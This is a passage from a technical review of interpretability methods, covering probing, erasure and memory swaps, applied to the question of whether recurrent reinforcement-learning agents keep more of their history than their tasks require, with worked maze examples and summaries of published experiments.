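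A better question is how much information a reader with limited computing power could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, these messages reveal as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

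To capture the difference, choose a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a fact *Y* that remains once you know the activations *X* is the average error of the best predictor in the family:

*H*_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)]

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true answer. The *usable information* is the improvement over predicting without the activations:

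*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

If the best linear probe always gives its preferred lane a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits and the usable information is 0.71 bits. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of predictors, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A network can therefore make its past easier to read without taking in anything new. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, if the family isn't too complex.

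The result depends on which family of probes is used. A hidden state might have one entry that records the sign, north or south, and another that records whether the episode's sign and lane were one of the pairs north-left and south-right. Together the two entries determine the lane. But if all four combinations of sign and lane are equally likely, the best linear probe can only give even odds, so the linearly usable information is zero. A network with several more layers could still work out the lane and act on it. A result of zero therefore rules out only a record of the lane that a linear probe can read.

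A family that is too powerful creates the opposite problem, since the probe may learn the answer by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this with a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random label and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorize them. On the real task of naming parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its *selectivity*. The linear probe's selectivity was 26 points and the other probe's was 4.5, so the linear probe's success on the real task is much better evidence about the network.

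A control task for an agent needs to attach its random labels to something that recurs across episodes. If every episode received a new random label, no probe could predict the labels of new episodes, and the check would be uninformative. An experimenter could instead show one of 200 wallpaper patterns at the start of the maze and give each pattern a fixed random label.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high score on the control task might come partly from the representation, which may identify the word, and not only from the probe. This objection matters more for agents than for words. For an agent's memory to raise the control score at the junction, it would have to identify a pattern the agent saw long ago, which would itself be excess history. The control score should therefore be reported as a finding as well as a measure of the probe's power.

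### Comparing with the untrained network and with the present

None of these measures separates what training added from what was already there. Doing so requires running the same probe on the same architecture with its initial random weights. The untrained network should process the trained agent's recorded episodes, because its own actions in the maze would produce different histories. If the probe scores higher on the trained network, training has made the lane easier to read, and if it scores lower, training has suppressed the lane. Equal scores suggest that the lane comes from the architecture.

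The probe must also have no way to infer the past from the present. Clues to the past arise easily. The robot arm, for example, sagged under heavier objects and so left a trace of their weight on the table. In the maze, if the left lane were one square longer than the right, a probe could infer the lane from any network that tracks time. The cleanest solution is to probe only within matched-state pairs that also share the current observation, the time step, the last action and, if the signs are unreliable, the belief those signs support.

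Exact matches may be rare in a rich environment. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) offer a substitute in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on a baseline alone and another on both the baseline and the network's representation, then subtract the first score from the second. For an agent, the baseline would be everything it can currently observe, and the difference would measure what the memory adds about the past.

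The second probe should receive both the memory and the present view. A memory might record the lane only in episodes where the present view doesn't reveal it. Probed alone, that memory could score lower than the view and appear to add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar problem in the language model RoBERTa. Subtracting one probe's score from the other's suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers, but a probe given both inputs showed that the portion the word itself doesn't reveal persists.

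### Erasing a fact

Suppose the lane passes all these checks. It could still be inert, and to find out whether it is, someone has to change the memory and watch what the agent does. (Gradient-based measures address a related question, which is how much a small change in an early observation would alter the present output.)

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Before erasure, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Word prediction accuracy was 94.0% before this information was erased and 94.2% after, so the layer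 they tested evidently contained information that wasn't needed to predict words. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of erasure.

Erasure can also do damage unrelated to the property. When Elazar and colleagues erased detailed parts of speech, word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 12%, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that the random deletions did more harm than the targeted ones. They then tried *mean projection*, which deletes one direction per class, from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. It needed 45 directions, where the older method had used 765. Accuracy fell to 65%, while deleting 45 random directions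 left it at 94%, so this loss came from erasing the property.

For a fact with two values, such as the lane, mean projection deletes the direction that runs from the average left-lane state to the average right-lane state. In a recurrent network, this removes the simple linear record of the lane from the state. In a transformer, a later layer may copy the lane again from an earlier token, so the experimenter has to erase it at every layer from which it could return.

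### Resetting and swapping memory

*MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a robot memory system of the same name and shows what broader interventions can establish. A model with 9 billion parameters processes camera frames and repeatedly sends a separate, fixed policy instructions for what to do next. The model's attention covers only the last eight frames, about six seconds, so anything earlier can influence a decision only through a recurrent state of 12.6 million numbers. The 16 test tasks include tracking a hidden cube as containers move and repeating a motion a given number of times.

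Park and colleagues changed the contents of the state during 800 test episodes and left all the weights alone:

| Contents of the recurrent state | Overall success | Counting tasks | Tasks that refer to earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own history | 57.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Demonstration video only | 39.5% | 13.0% | 57.0% |
| State from another episode of the same task | 36.6% | 42.0% | 28.0% |

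In the state swap (last row), the model received the state from the corresponding point of a different episode before each decision. It failed 187 episodes that it had solved with its own state, and solved 25 that it had previously failed. The intervention results come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a lopsided difference. The model's decisions therefore depend on what is in the state.

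A reset is harder to interpret, because a model that relies on its memory may do badly without it even if the task could be done another way. Park and colleagues found that a model trained without recurrent memory from the start reached 38.2%, while the model whose memory they kept clearing reached only 26.8%. A swap gives the model the kind of state it normally encounters. On the counting tasks, swaps also lowered performance much less than resets did, perhaps because another episode at the same stage often has about the same count.

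Park and colleagues also compared their model with the public version they started from. With attention limited to the current frame, the trained model correctly answered 91.1% of questions about past events with the state and 33.7% without it. The public version correctly answered 35.7% with the state and 31.2% without it. Park and colleagues conclude that the state carries the history only after their training. The reservoir effect suggests a weaker conclusion, because the public version's state might have held the same events in a form that the model had not yet learned to read. Training the same probe on both states would show whether it did.

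A more basic limit is that MemJev's swap replaced the whole state, including everything the robot needed to remember. The tasks can't be done reliably without remembering the past, so the drop from 57.3% to 36.6% is evidence that the model uses required memory, but it doesn't show whether the model uses excess history. A test of excess history would need to swap states between two episodes that agree on everything the task requires and differ only in a fact it doesn't require.

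Swapping the entire hidden state of a recurrent agent at the moment of decision adds little to directly comparing the two episodes involved. The hidden state and the current observation together fix the action probabilities, so an agent at the junction with another episode's memory will choose actions with the same probabilities as in that episode. Swaps are more informative when they change only part of the memory, or when they happen earlier and the agent then meets new observations.

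A partial swap that has no effect also needs careful interpretation, because a fact can influence behaviour even when changing one shared direction does nothing. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into runs where the model had to answer at once. For each question, they computed a direction from the states that produced correct answers and those that didn't. Turning the model's state toward that direction raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B. Turning it toward the average direction for a whole task left accuracy at 46%, although linear probes could tell the two kinds of state apart on new questions.

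### A protocol for the maze

These checks fit together as follows for the two-lane T-maze, where the sign is required memory and the lane is the candidate for excess.

1. Write down everything that training rewards. If that includes predicting a wall colour that depends on the starting lane, the lane is required and the experiment needs another surplus fact.

2. Make the histories varied. An agent that always walks east in the plain maze can have only four, one for each combination of sign and lane. A network with fixed weights then has only four possible states at the junction, and every test episode repeats a training one. Random, useless observations along the corridor, as in Bakker's second maze, fix this as long as they are independent of the lane. The probe's test episodes should contain sequences that it didn't see in training.

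3. Train several agents from different random starts, and save each network before training. Keep the agents that turn correctly, and replay their episodes through their own untrained networks.

4. Probe for the sign at the junction. A successful agent must have it somewhere, so if the probe fails, it is too weak or the experimenter is looking in the wrong place. Then probe for the lane, using only episodes with the same sign, in both the trained and the untrained network.

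5. Compare the agent's action probabilities between lanes across many matched-state pairs. Comparing only the turns could miss a shift from 99% to 90% in favour of the correct one. If the agent also predicts future reward, compare those predictions too, because the lane might affect them without affecting the turn.

6. Swap only the part of the memory that lies along the lane direction, and do the same with random directions of equal size. Swap the sign direction as well. If that doesn't change the turn, the method isn't working, and a null result for the lane means nothing.

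The lane results then have different meanings depending on how they combine:

| Lane probe | Do actions depend on the lane? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the untrained network, fails on the trained one | No | Training removed the lane or put it in a form the probe can't read |
| Works equally well on both | No | The agent stores the lane, but probably didn't learn to, and has shown no use for it |
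| Works better on the trained network | No | Training made the lane easier to read, perhaps for another training objective or as a side effect |
| Works equally well on both | Yes | The storage came with the architecture, and training produced the use |
| Works better on the trained network | Yes | Training shaped both the record and its use |
| Fails on the trained network | Yes | The probe missed a record that must exist |

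A "yes" means that the agent has a path-dependent policy. If the swap in step 6 reproduces the difference, the record along that direction is at least part of the cause. The fourth row is easy to overlook, but Wang and colleagues' frozen agents were much like it with the cue they had to recall. Their memory was random, and they still learned to act on it. An overseer who dismissed every record that also appears in an untrained network would miss cases like this.

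A negative result applies only to the situations tested. An agent might ignore its lane at every ordinary junction and respond to it only after some later cue, so the comparison has to include every situation where the lane might plausibly matter.

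## What do recurrent agents keep when part of the world is hidden?

Recurrent agents that can't see everything learn to keep something close to a belief state. Training also removes some, but not all, of the information that is irrelevant to the task. The evidence comes from mazes, slot machines, simulated houses and a foraging game. Each experiment includes only some of the checks described above.

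### Beliefs become easier to read

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the T-maze to estimate each action's value from the history. They compared five kinds of recurrent unit, including LSTMs and GRUs, and trained each kind four times. Throughout training, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct belief state. They could compute the belief state because they knew the rules of the maze.

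The estimate comes from a separate network, *T*, which takes a hidden state and a belief and returns a score. In real pairs, both come from the same moment of the same episode. In shuffled pairs, the belief comes from some other moment. Training adjusts *T* to maximize

*Î* = E_real[*T*] − log E_shuffled[*e*^*T*]

If hidden states contain no information about beliefs, the two kinds of pair are indistinguishable and the best achievable value is zero. The more information they contain, the better *T* can distinguish the pairs and the higher the estimate is. With unlimited data and a flexible enough *T*, the estimate would reach the true mutual information, but in practice it is normally lower.

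With a corridor of 50 squares, the estimate rose with the *return*, the total discounted reward in an episode. Their linear correlation was 0.82 across all networks and stages of training. No network with an estimate below 5 bits reached the maximum return. The best had about 6.5 bits, close to the 6.7 needed to identify one of the 102 task states.

The correlation was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.60, in four other settings. One was a corridor of 100 squares, and another was a maze where the agent's moves sometimes went in a random direction. The other two were versions of Mountain Hike, in which the agent tries to reach a summit using only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

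The agent needs to remember only one bit to choose its turn, but these networks also had to estimate values, which depend on how far the agent still has to walk. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 2%, so a treasure worth 4 at the junction is worth 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or 1.46, at the start of the corridor. This training objective therefore requires the networks to remember the agent's position.

Because of the reservoir effect, the rise in the estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the networks took in more information. The amount that *T* could extract from 10,000 samples presumably grew, and that amount is closer to usable information than to mutual information in the strict sense.

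The rise in information about beliefs could also be an artefact. As an agent learns, it visits more of the corridor, so its beliefs become more varied and there is more to know about them. But the information also rose when Lambrechts and colleagues tested the GRU networks on episodes generated with fully random actions. The mix of histories in those episodes stays the same throughout training, so this result helps to rule out the artefact.

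### Useless readings fade but do not vanish

Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four irrelevant variables to each task to see what happens to information the agent doesn't need. Each variable is a random walk, a number that changes by a random amount at each step. The agent receives a noisy reading of each variable, but the variables don't affect movement or reward.

As the GRU networks trained, their information about the relevant part of the belief rose and their information about the irrelevant part fell. The same generally happened with the other recurrent units, except the bistable recurrent cell. In the T-maze, its information about the irrelevant part didn't fall even with one added variable. With four added variables, its information about the relevant part didn't rise either, and it never came near the best return.

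Shorter episodes could explain some of the fall. An untrained agent may wander for up to 150 steps, while a trained one finishes in 51. A random walk doesn't spread as far in 51 steps, so there is less to know about its position. But the information kept falling long after the agents had reached the optimal policy and their episodes had stopped getting shorter, so at least the later part of the fall must come from changes in the network.

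With four irrelevant variables, the agent's memory still held more information about them than about the maze at the end of training. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to the high entropy of the irrelevant process, because four wandering numbers take more information to describe than a position and a side.

This result is easy to misread as a large store of useless memories. For the noise levels in the experiment, the best estimate *m* of an irrelevant variable soon settles into

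*m*ₜ = 0.62 *o*ₜ + 0.38 *m*ₜ₋₁

where *o*ₜ is the newest reading. A reading from five steps ago has a weight of only 0.5%. The belief about the variable is thus mostly a restatement of what the agent is sensing now, and the newest reading enters the hidden state at that same step. Fifty steps into an episode, the newest reading of one variable supplies about 3.6 bits about the best estimate. Four variables would supply about 14 bits, twice as much as there is to know about the maze.

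A network that forgot every earlier reading could therefore still score higher on the irrelevant variables than on the relevant ones. To isolate memory, an experimenter would have to subtract what the newest reading reveals, as conditional probing does. The experiment is good evidence that training makes useless information harder to decode from the hidden state, but weaker evidence about how much useless history the trained networks retain.

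### A comparison that runs both ways

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) instead compared the whole memory of a trained agent with the smallest memory that would be enough, using 14 tasks with known ideal solutions. In ten of them, an LSTM network watches a series of random observations, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias, and predicts the next one. In the other four, it repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem called a two-armed *bandit*. Each episode lasts 20 steps and begins with a new bias or new payouts.

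The trained networks behaved almost exactly like a *Bayes-optimal* agent, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and makes the best possible use of them. That agent needs to remember only the number of heads and tails for the coin, and the number of wins and losses on each machine for slot machines that either pay or don't.

Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether each agent could *simulate* the other. Let *g* be the rule by which an agent updates its state *s* after an input *x*, and *f* the rule that produces its output. Agent *M* simulates agent *N* if some function *φ* translates every state of *N* into a state of *M* so that

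*φ*(*g*_N(*x*, *s*)) = *g*_M(*x*, *φ*(*s*)) and *f*_N(*x*, *s*) = *f*_M(*x*, *φ*(*s*))

In words, translating and then updating gives the same result as updating and then translating, and the outputs agree.

Surplus memory makes this relation hold in only one direction. Suppose the network ends up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. *φ* can translate from the network to the ideal agent by sending both states to "two heads, one tail", but it can't translate back, because it would have to send that single state to two different network states.

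Exact simulation is too strict for networks with continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to serve as *φ* in each direction and measured the errors on new episodes. When they translated the trained network's states into ideal ones, the errors in both state and output were almost negligible. When they translated ideal states into the trained network's, the outputs often didn't match. They conclude that the information the networks store is sufficient but probably not minimal, and suspect that the networks distinguish some sequences that differ only in order. Such distinctions could add a lot of information. Over 20 flips, the number of heads takes 4.4 bits and the order takes up to another 11.7.

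Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores the order of the flips, but they didn't measure this. Part of the asymmetry might come from their method. Before fitting *φ*, they reduced the network's state to the two to four directions in which it varied most, which covered between 88% and 97% of the variation after training. When they ran the network from a translated state, they set every other direction to its average. If the output layer relied on something in the remaining variation, the outputs would be wrong even if the network held no surplus history. A more direct test would be to check whether a probe can tell apart the order of sequences with the same number of heads, in both the trained and the untrained network.

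Success in the easy direction, translating a network's states into ideal states, is little evidence of learning. In many tasks, the states of untrained networks translated about as accurately as those of trained ones, which Mikulik and colleagues attribute to the reservoir effect.

### A cleaner readout from a cluttered memory

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated this comparison on a wider range of tasks and asked whether learning to predict would make the memory more compact. Their standard agent learns from reward alone. It has a recurrent layer of 256 units, then a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units, then the layers that choose actions. The predictive agent has the same recurrent and narrow layers, but these learn only to predict the next observation and reward. A separate policy network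 takes the narrow layer's output and learns from reward how to act, and its training doesn't change the recurrent or narrow layers.

One of the tasks is the Tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The agent can also give up one point to listen, and what it hears is correct 80% or 70% of the time. The ideal belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. If the agent hears "left" and then "right", it should be exactly as unsure as if it had heard nothing. In the dynamic version, the tiger sometimes changes doors.

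The table gives the error, multiplied by 100, when Kuo and colleagues predicted a trained agent's state from the ideal belief. A low error means the belief nearly determines the state, so the state can contain little other information.

| Task | Narrow layer, reward only | Narrow layer, predictive | Recurrent layer, reward only | Recurrent layer, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
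| Bandit with changing payouts | 2.4 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Tiger, 80% accurate | 8.0 | 2.9 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accurate | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

The predictive agent's narrow layer came closest to the ideal belief in all of these tasks. But in the ordinary bandit and the Tiger problem, its recurrent layer was further from minimal than that of the agent that learned from reward alone.

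The recurrent layer matters more here because it carries memory from step to step, while the narrow layer is only a readout. Predictive training therefore didn't remove the surplus from memory, but it did give the policy a readout with less surplus in it. A surplus fact that stays out of the narrow layer can't affect the current action, though it could still reach that layer later, after some new observation.

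These figures depend on the scale of each layer and are not in bits, so comparing the two agents at the same layer is safer than comparing layers. The ideal belief may also leave out information that training requires. Tiger episodes last a fixed number of steps, between 20 and 40, and future reward depends on how many are left, but a belief about the tiger does not include the step count. The standard agent learns to estimate future reward from the same memory, so some of its apparent surplus may be a count of the steps.

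The oracle bandit shows that an agent can store too much and too little at once. One of ten machines pays 5 points and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh pays less than 1 on average, but the exact amount reveals which machine is the good one. The episode lasts six steps, so the agent should try the eleventh machine once and then stick with the one it indicates. Only the predictive agent learned to do this. The standard agent learned to try the eleventh machine but didn't use the information consistently. The 51.3 in the table measures variation in its narrow layer that the ideal belief couldn't explain. Predicting the ideal belief from the narrow layer gave an error of 6.5 for the standard agent and 0.08 for the predictive one, so the standard agent's narrow layer was also missing information it needed.

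Li and colleagues found that training a network to predict could add to its surplus, which seems to conflict with this result. The results probably differ because the networks had to predict different things. In the Tiger problem, what the agent hears next and the right choice of door both depend on where the tiger is, so prediction and action require the same belief. In Li and colleagues' corridor, prediction required remembering a drift that the expert ignored.

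Predictive training also penalized large changes in the belief from step to step, which could have kept the narrow layer compact. But when Kuo and colleagues removed the penalty, the figure rose only from 0.8 to 1.0 for the two-armed bandit and fell from 1.1 to 0.5 for the bandit with changing payouts. The layer's narrowness can't be the whole explanation either, because the standard agent's layer was just as narrow. So the prediction task is the most likely cause.

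### What blind navigators remember

The tasks so far have small, exactly known beliefs. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied a task where the useful history is much richer. Their agent moves through 3D scans of real houses without vision. At each step, it receives the goal's location and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It can detect walls only when a move takes it less far than it should. An LSTM provides its memory, and training rewards it for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there.

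In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Its path efficiency was 62.9%, where a successful episode scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failure scores zero. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the memory to the most recent steps, performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. With no memory of earlier steps, the agent almost always failed.

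One experiment tested what an agent's memory contained by transferring it to a second agent of the same design. After the first agent reached the goal, the second began at the original starting point, with the first agent's final memory as its initial memory. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%.

Comparing the second agent's 85.0% with the first agent's 62.9% overstates how much the memory helps. The experiment leaves out episodes in which the first agent failed, which alone would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. Wijmans and colleagues also trained second agents that began with a blank memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that they had led along the first agent's route. Both scored about 72%, so the trained memory added about 13 points. The untrained network's memory added nothing, so the benefit must have come from training. The trained memory helped just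 as much when the second agent had to go from the goal back to the start.

This transplant differs from an ordinary state swap because the second agents had practised with transplanted memories and could learn to read them. It is more like a probe that outputs a route. It shows that the memory contains usable information about the house, but not that the first agent used all of it.

The transplant takes place after the first agent has reached the goal, when all it has left to do is stop. Its inputs already include its own position and the goal, so its required memory is zero. Knowing the layout was useful earlier, when the agent had to find a way around obstacles, but now it is excess history. No later step in the episode could have trained the agent to clear it.

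Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to use the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area covered by either plan. The average score was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the untrained network's.

The memory was incomplete, however. Wijmans and colleagues used another decoder to estimate where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, its estimates were off by about 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it was given a hidden state from an unrelated episode. It did worse on detours, which they define as stretches of path that roughly form a loop. Of the 216 episodes they labelled by hand, 62% had at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps.

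Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours. That would make sense, because once the agent is back where it was, the shape of the loop hardly matters as long as the agent remembers that there is no way through. But detours may also be harder to decode even if the memory records all parts of the path equally well. On a direct route, a decoder can guess much of the earlier path from the agent's present position and the number of steps elapsed, and this guess would be less reliable on a loop. Running the same decoder on the untrained network's memory, as they did for the floor plans, would help to separate the two explanations.

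The second agent's routes left out many of the first agent's detours. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting, but an agent that remembered a dead end perfectly would also have good reason to avoid it, so the shortcuts don't show whether the detours were forgotten.

Repeating the floor-plan test on agents with a depth camera gave an unclear result. The trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than the untrained network's on shared area (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). Agents with a depth camera may have less need to remember walls because they can see them.

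### When the record of the past is useful

In some tasks, agents benefit from remembering what they have done. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a game in which an agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators in a large arena. The agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of a 96 by 96 world, and every episode has a new layout. Eating uses up the food in a patch, so the agent has to find another patch or come back later.

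Trained agents with a GRU memory first explored in widening loops and then returned to places where they had found food. They tended to choose patches where they had eaten less often. An agent without recurrent memory did much worse. The choice of patch depends on the agent's past actions, but the amount of food left in a patch is part of the task state, and the agent can't see it from a distance. The task therefore requires the agent to remember its meals, at least as far as this helps to predict where food remains.

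Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave some agents the extra training task of reporting their own position relative to where they began. A readable record of position in those agents is not evidence that they store more than they need, because they were trained to report it. Agents without the extra task did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute to their inability to predict their own position. Training on reward alone can therefore fail to produce a clear record even of something useful.

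Removing most of the network's connections during training, with a target of 90%, didn't hurt performance. In some cases it made spatial information easier to decode from the network's memory.

### Why some surplus goes and some stays

Lambrechts and colleagues saw useless information in memory fall during training, and Mikulik and colleagues found signs of a surplus after training. These results are compatible because the amount can fall far without reaching zero. They also concern different kinds of surplus, which enter the memory in different ways.

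The irrelevant readings have inputs of their own. A network can reduce the weights on those inputs and shut out the whole stream without losing anything. It can't do this with coin flips, because it has to take in every flip in order to count them. Their order may then come along as a by-product. Imagine a memory unit that adds 1 for each head but also fades by 1% at every step:

*h*ₜ = 0.99 *h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ

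A counter that fades slightly at each step holds 1.9801 after heads-tails-heads and 1.99 after tails-heads-heads. The two sequences leave different states, but the difference has almost no effect on the next prediction. Only a counter that never faded would remove the order completely, and training puts little pressure on the counter to be that exact.

The way training works gives a more general reason to expect leftovers. Gradient descent changes a weight *w* according to its effect on the loss *L*, which passes through the hidden state *h* and the output *y*:

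∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*y* · ∂*y*/∂*h* · ∂*h*/∂*w*

Suppose that *w* only helps to write a surplus fact into some direction of the hidden state. As long as that fact disturbs the output, the gradient is usually not zero and training will reduce the disturbance. Training can stop the network from writing the fact, which removes the record. It can also adjust the later layers so that they no longer read the fact, which leaves the record in place and makes the middle factor zero along that direction. If later hidden states also don't turn the fact into something the output depends on, the loss won't train the network to stop writing it unless a penalty on memory or on the size of the weights is added.

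This may also explain why the amount of irrelevant information in Lambrechts and colleagues' networks kept falling after the agents had learned to act optimally. A network can choose the right action while its value estimates are still somewhat wrong, because it only has to rank that action first. Useless readings that affect those estimates would add to the error, so training would continue to suppress them even though the agent's behaviour no longer improved.

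In these experiments and those of Li and colleagues, the extra information that the networks kept had mostly been useful at some point or was linked to something useful. The blind navigators still stored their floor plans when they reached the goal. Li and colleagues' networks kept nearly all of three memorized bits after learning that they needed only one. The flip order, if the networks do store it, comes from observations that they had to process anyway. The networks kept less of the information that was never useful. The irrelevant readings faded from memory, and Li and colleagues' imitators kept almost nothing about an object's mass.

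That pattern comes from a handful of experiments that used different networks and measures and were not designed to test it. If it holds, a recurrent agent in the two-lane maze should retain little about its lane by the time it reaches the junction. It would be more likely to retain this information if it had needed it earlier, for instance to get past an obstacle halfway along the corridor.

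## Do agents rely on the past when the present observation is enough?

Excess history is easier to recognise when the present observation contains everything the agent needs. If the road sign stood at the junction instead of the start of the maze, an agent could read it there and turn correctly with no memory. Any effect of the past on its turn would then come from surplus memory. A recurrent network will carry some trace of the past anyway, as Wang and colleagues showed with frozen networks, so the question here is whether the agent's outputs depend on that trace.

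### The same game, fully and partly visible

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten small video games to study this question. Each game has two versions with the same underlying rules, screen format and five actions. One version shows everything that matters, and the other hides some of it. In the second version of Breakout, for example, the ball disappears.

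They trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a GRU, an LRU and a transformer, five times each. Every agent had a connection that bypassed the memory and carried the current observation straight to the layers that estimate the value of each action, so in the fully visible games the agent could ignore its memory without losing anything.

To find out whether it did, Wang and colleagues measured how much the value estimates at step *n* would change if the pixels of an earlier observation *o*ₜ changed slightly. They divided this by the total for all the observations so far:

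*δ*(*t*) = Σₐ ‖∂*Q*(*ŝ*ₙ, *a*)/∂*o*ₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂*Q*(*ŝ*ₙ, *a*)/∂*o*ᵢ‖₁

Here *Q*(*ŝ*ₙ, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a*, *ŝ*ₙ is the agent's summary of the situation, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of the derivatives over all pixels. The *recall density* is *δ* averaged over many episodes, lined up by the fraction of the episode that has passed. An agent that used only the present would have all of its recall density at the end.

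In every fully visible game, observations from the first two-thirds of the episode substantially influenced the agents' value estimates. Wang and colleagues call this *value smearing*. They found the same pattern in agents trained with two other algorithms, PPO and DQN, although they tested DQN on only three games.

### What the gradients leave open

Recall density measures shares, so the past can have a large share even if each earlier observation has only a tiny effect. Suppose a small change to the present observation moves the value estimate by 1 unit, and the same change to any one of 100 earlier observations moves it by 0.01 units. The past then accounts for half the recall density.

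A gradient also measures how sensitive the output is to an old observation, not what the agent has stored. If an agent stores its lane but no later layer uses that record, the gradient through the record is zero. A nonzero gradient shows that some trace of an old observation survived and affected the output, which a probe alone can't show. But it doesn't show which facts the trace contains or whether training put it there. Running the same measurement on untrained networks would help determine whether training was responsible.

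Some smearing may be accurate. The network estimates how much reward this particular agent will collect. If the agent's memory affects its later actions, two copies in the same state with different memories can have different expected rewards.

Wang and colleagues trained an agent to predict only the immediate reward in the fully visible version of CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Later actions can't affect that reward, yet the agent's estimates still responded to old frames. This is evidence against the innocent explanation, but it isn't strong, because in the usual form of CartPole every step earns the same reward until the pole falls. The network therefore had little to predict, and the sensitivities could have been very small.

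### An old disturbance and a new action

Wang and colleagues also tested changes larger than the tiny ones that gradients measure. They recorded episodes, added noise to a single frame, and ran the network on the altered recording. The later frames were unchanged, so any difference in the later outputs had to come through memory. In CartPole, the noise could still change which action an agent with an LRU rated highest 50 or even 100 steps later.

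Noise might have this effect because the layers that process images handle it badly. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues instead shuffled the first few observations of an episode, so that each frame was one the agent might see in normal play and only the order was wrong. The effects were similar, even in a transformer agent, which has no recurrent state. Wang and colleagues call the effect in recurrent agents *recurrent state contamination*.

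These tests come close to comparing a matched-state pair, but the agent would never encounter a burst of noise or a scrambled opening in ordinary play. An agent could respond badly to both and still respond to a situation the same way whichever ordinary history led to it. The results are also a small set of examples, so they don't measure how often agents fail. A changed preference may not hurt performance if two actions are almost equally good, as pushing left and pushing right often are when the pole is nearly upright.

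### How far back, and does the agent need it?

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, combined a gradient measure with a test of behaviour. Their measure is an average look-back in steps. For a window of *T* steps,

*ρ* = Σₜ *w*ₜ (*T* − *t*) / Σₜ *w*ₜ

where *w*ₜ is the average sensitivity of all the later outputs to the observation at step *t*. In fully visible CartPole, the look-back was 1.9 steps for a GRU, 9.6 for an LSTM and 9.9 for a design called long expressive memory (LEM). It was 12.4 for LinOSS, a linear recurrent network built from oscillating units. All four kinds of agent played well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the LSTM and LEM agents really do rely on a longer history than the task needs.

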